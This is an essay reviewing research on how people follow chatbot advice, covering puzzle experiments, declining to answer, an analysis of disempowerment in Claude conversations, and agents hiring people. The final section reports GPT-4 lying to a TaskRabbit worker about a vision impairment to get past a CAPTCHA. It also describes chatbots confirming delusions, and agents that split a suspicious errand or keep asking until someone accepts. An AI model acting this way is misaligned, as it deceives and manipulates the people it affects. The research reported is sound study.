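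In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Using the assistant was optional, and participants did not use it on nearly half of the puzzles.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
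|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which participants opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers followed, when they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% overstates how many judgments the assistant changed, because the planted errors were mistakes that people often make by themselves. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, including those on which nobody opened the chat. If it had no effect on those, the drop on the others was

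14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

For every 100 times people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times but gave only about 27 fewer correct answers as a result. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

The same problem affects the measure of surrender. Shaw and Nave count a surrender whenever someone consults the assistant and follows its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73% of the cases where someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. A person who thinks hard about a puzzle, makes the tempting mistake and then sees the assistant agree would also count as having surrendered.

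The effect on confidence is harder to explain away. People with the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those with the assistant did not become significantly less confident when they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

### Paying people to be right

A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate, but frequent users of the assistant still did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In the third experiment, to encourage more care, half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 20% in the other group.

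| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Incentives and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points when people worked alone but by only 15 when the assistant was wrong. The accuracy lost to wrong advice therefore grew from about 12 points to 19. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but it suggests that people rejected more bad answers mainly because they tried harder at the puzzles.

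The design also cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback. Payment gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that the assistant makes mistakes. An employer who wants staff to catch a chatbot's errors would need to know which matters, because paying for accuracy is easy, but immediate feedback is impossible when nobody knows the right answer yet.

### Giving up "I don't know"

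People can also decide that they don't know enough to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say so. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

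The researchers chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, because it got these questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across the groups that were not playing for money, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI. If people had used the advice only on questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have got at least as many right as without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence, which only one experiment recorded, rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

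Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows their results in the last experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically.

| With money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 39% | 7% |
| Wrong | 34% | 79% |
| Average result per question | −0.7 cents | −6.5 cents |

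Both groups would have done better by declining every question. The AI group lost about nine times as much.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot cannot be sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked a weak model and questions it would fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has good reason to expect another right answer. The experiments show that people's willingness to admit ignorance depends heavily on whether an answer is available. They do not show whether people would admit ignorance more often after seeing the model fail.

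### When following a chatbot makes sense

Following a usually reliable adviser is not a mistake in itself, and both research groups accept this. Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", and their own figures support the point. With an assistant that was right about half the time, people averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% alone. If *p* is the share of answers the assistant gets right, and people treat it the same way whatever *p* is, they break even when

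p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5 = 45.8

which gives p ≈ 0.36. Even participants who followed four out of five of its mistakes were better off with the assistant as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

How reliable an adviser needs to be also depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and doing nothing costs nothing, acting on the advice is worthwhile only when

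p > l / (g + l).

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in the film experiments, advice is worth following only if it is right more than half the time. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a wrong "yes" would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good. A "yes" must then be more than 99% reliable, so an adviser that is right 95% of the time would not be reliable enough, although it would be for choosing a film.

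A user rarely knows *p* for the question at hand. A driver who uses the same navigation app every day learns roughly how good it is, but a chatbot user can infer little about its reliability on tax law from its record on recipes. Its answers also sound equally confident on both.

Checking can make up for this when it is easy. Anyone who receives the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle can add up the prices in a few seconds and see that they come to $1.20. Skipping such a quick check is a mistake even if the assistant is usually right. People who did not remember the scene could not check the answers to the film questions this way, but they could say "I don't know" without penalty.

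Advice can also correct mistakes people make when deciding alone. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios built around well-known biases, such as continuing to spend on something that is failing because of the money already spent. AI support could reduce the biases, though its effect depended on the bias and the design of the AI.

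### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

Unlike puzzles, many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to someone does not by itself meet this definition. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is not disempowered if the advice is accurate and serves what the patient cares about.

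People can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers instead rated the potential for distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the chatbot could distort | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
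| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to it | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

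In some of the conversations about dating, users asked what to say at every step. Claude wrote each message for them, including the emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending it. The users could have ignored the advice, but they appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one.

Another Claude model rated the conversations, and rates this low depend heavily on its accuracy. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe ones. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for nearly two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. They have published their prompts,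 so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

### What users' ratings and transcripts leave out

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average.

Approval was below average, however, when users showed signs of having acted on distorted values or sent messages that did not reflect what they wanted. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because someone who sends a bad message soon gets a reply, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never learn that it is false.

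A company that trained its chatbot to maximise approval could make it worse for the people it misleads. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. Users can reject a chatbot's advice, but they have no say in how the company scores answers during training.

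The transcripts contain little evidence of what people did afterwards. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably a minimum, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who sent a hurtful message that Claude had drafted might have written a worse one alone. A person who ended a relationship after Claude called their partner "toxic" may have already decided to leave, and may have been right to. To find out how much chatbots change what people do, researchers have to randomly assign people to different conversations and follow up with them.

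### Whether people act on the advice, and whether it helps

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

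People followed chatbots' advice on serious matters as well as trivial ones. More than 60% followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems did what the chatbot suggested. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These figures rely on people's own reports, and some people may have exaggerated. The control group's 59.5% is also a reason to doubt the measure, because it suggests that many people will say they followed a chatbot's advice after a chat about gardening or football. Some of those who discussed a problem would have done the same thing anyway. For example, if a chatbot tells someone who has already bought running shoes to exercise more, a run the next morning counts as following advice. A better control group would discuss the same problems with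 a friend or write about them alone.

The chatbot's advice did not make people happier than the hobby chats did. Well-being dipped temporarily after the advice, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ. This result is disappointing for the chatbot but somewhat reassuring about harm. However, the researchers' filter blocked the few potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, so the trial does not show what happens without a filter.

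*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people read invented medical cases, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to go to hospital. Those who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who used their ordinary sources, such as a web search.

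The chatbots did well on standard medical tests without human users, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. People did not know which symptoms to mention, and they struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. Better questions from the chatbot might fix the first of these problems. The trial tested older models, and newer ones may well ask them. Participants were reading about someone else's illness, so, unlike real patients, they could not notice a symptom that was missing from the text.

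Repeated use also differs from a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had their answers to a survey about their lives. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have changed over the same period without one. The researchers also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people for it.

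### Users who feel more capable

Many regular users think chatbots give them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, interviewed users at home and at work and had them keep diaries.

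The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's own life. A parent in Singapore had not known what to ask about support services for their autistic son, but after using a chatbot felt able to test the clinicians' expertise. A woman there believed that better emails had earned her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues.

Some people who use chatbots heavily may follow them less blindly than their use suggests. One American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly said the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student whose investment advice from the chatbot included an invented figure said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable".

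They also had worries. One man stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum because he was afraid of "getting dumb". His fear resembles the concern about drivers who stop learning their way around.

The study is a useful correction to research that looks only for harm, but it recruited people who used chatbots every day, so it missed anyone who had tried one, found it useless or harmful, and given up. The gains are also self-reported. For example, the woman who credited her emails for her raise may have earned it by getting better at her job.

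The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives, with little money or few people to rely on. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion was highest among vulnerable users. Both findings can be true, because someone with no one else to ask has the most to gain from good advice and is least likely to be told when advice is bad.

The same event can appear as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. One of the 51 users said a chatbot had helped her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. If she had asked Claude what to do and it had replied "you must leave", the transcript might have counted as potential distortion of her values. Whether she gained control depends on whether he was unfaithful and whether she wanted to leave. An interviewer could ask her about both, but a program that reads a single transcript cannot.

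### Agents that hire and instruct people

An AI agent is a model that can take many steps, such as sending messages, making bookings and paying bills, towards a goal its owner has set. When a task requires physical work, an agent can ask a person to do it.

An early example comes from safety tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. With some help from researchers, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker was free to refuse, but didn't know that the request came from software, which might have been a reason to refuse.

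RentAHuman, a website where agents can search for people and book them for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. A person can turn down a task, and an agent's owner can withdraw it or switch the agent off. But owners use agents to avoid supervising every step, so an owner may never have read the task, and the person who does it may see only a small part of the plan. For example, an agent could hire one person to collect a parcel and another to deliver it to a different address. Each errand would look harmless, and neither person could tell whether the parcel was stolen.

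A refusal may not stop the task either. Suppose 80% of people would refuse a suspicious errand, and the agent offers it to ten people in turn. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An owner could prevent this by having the agent stop and report back when someone refuses a task because it seems wrong, instead of asking the next person.

An agent that scheduled shifts for an employer would have more power than one that offers single errands, because a worker who refused a shift might lose future ones. The worker would be in a similar position to a warehouse picker, and would need a manager who could change the schedule and had time to listen. None of the experiments on chatbot advice tested people whose pay depended on the software, so the rates at which people followed advice in them are a poor guide to how often workers would obey an agent.
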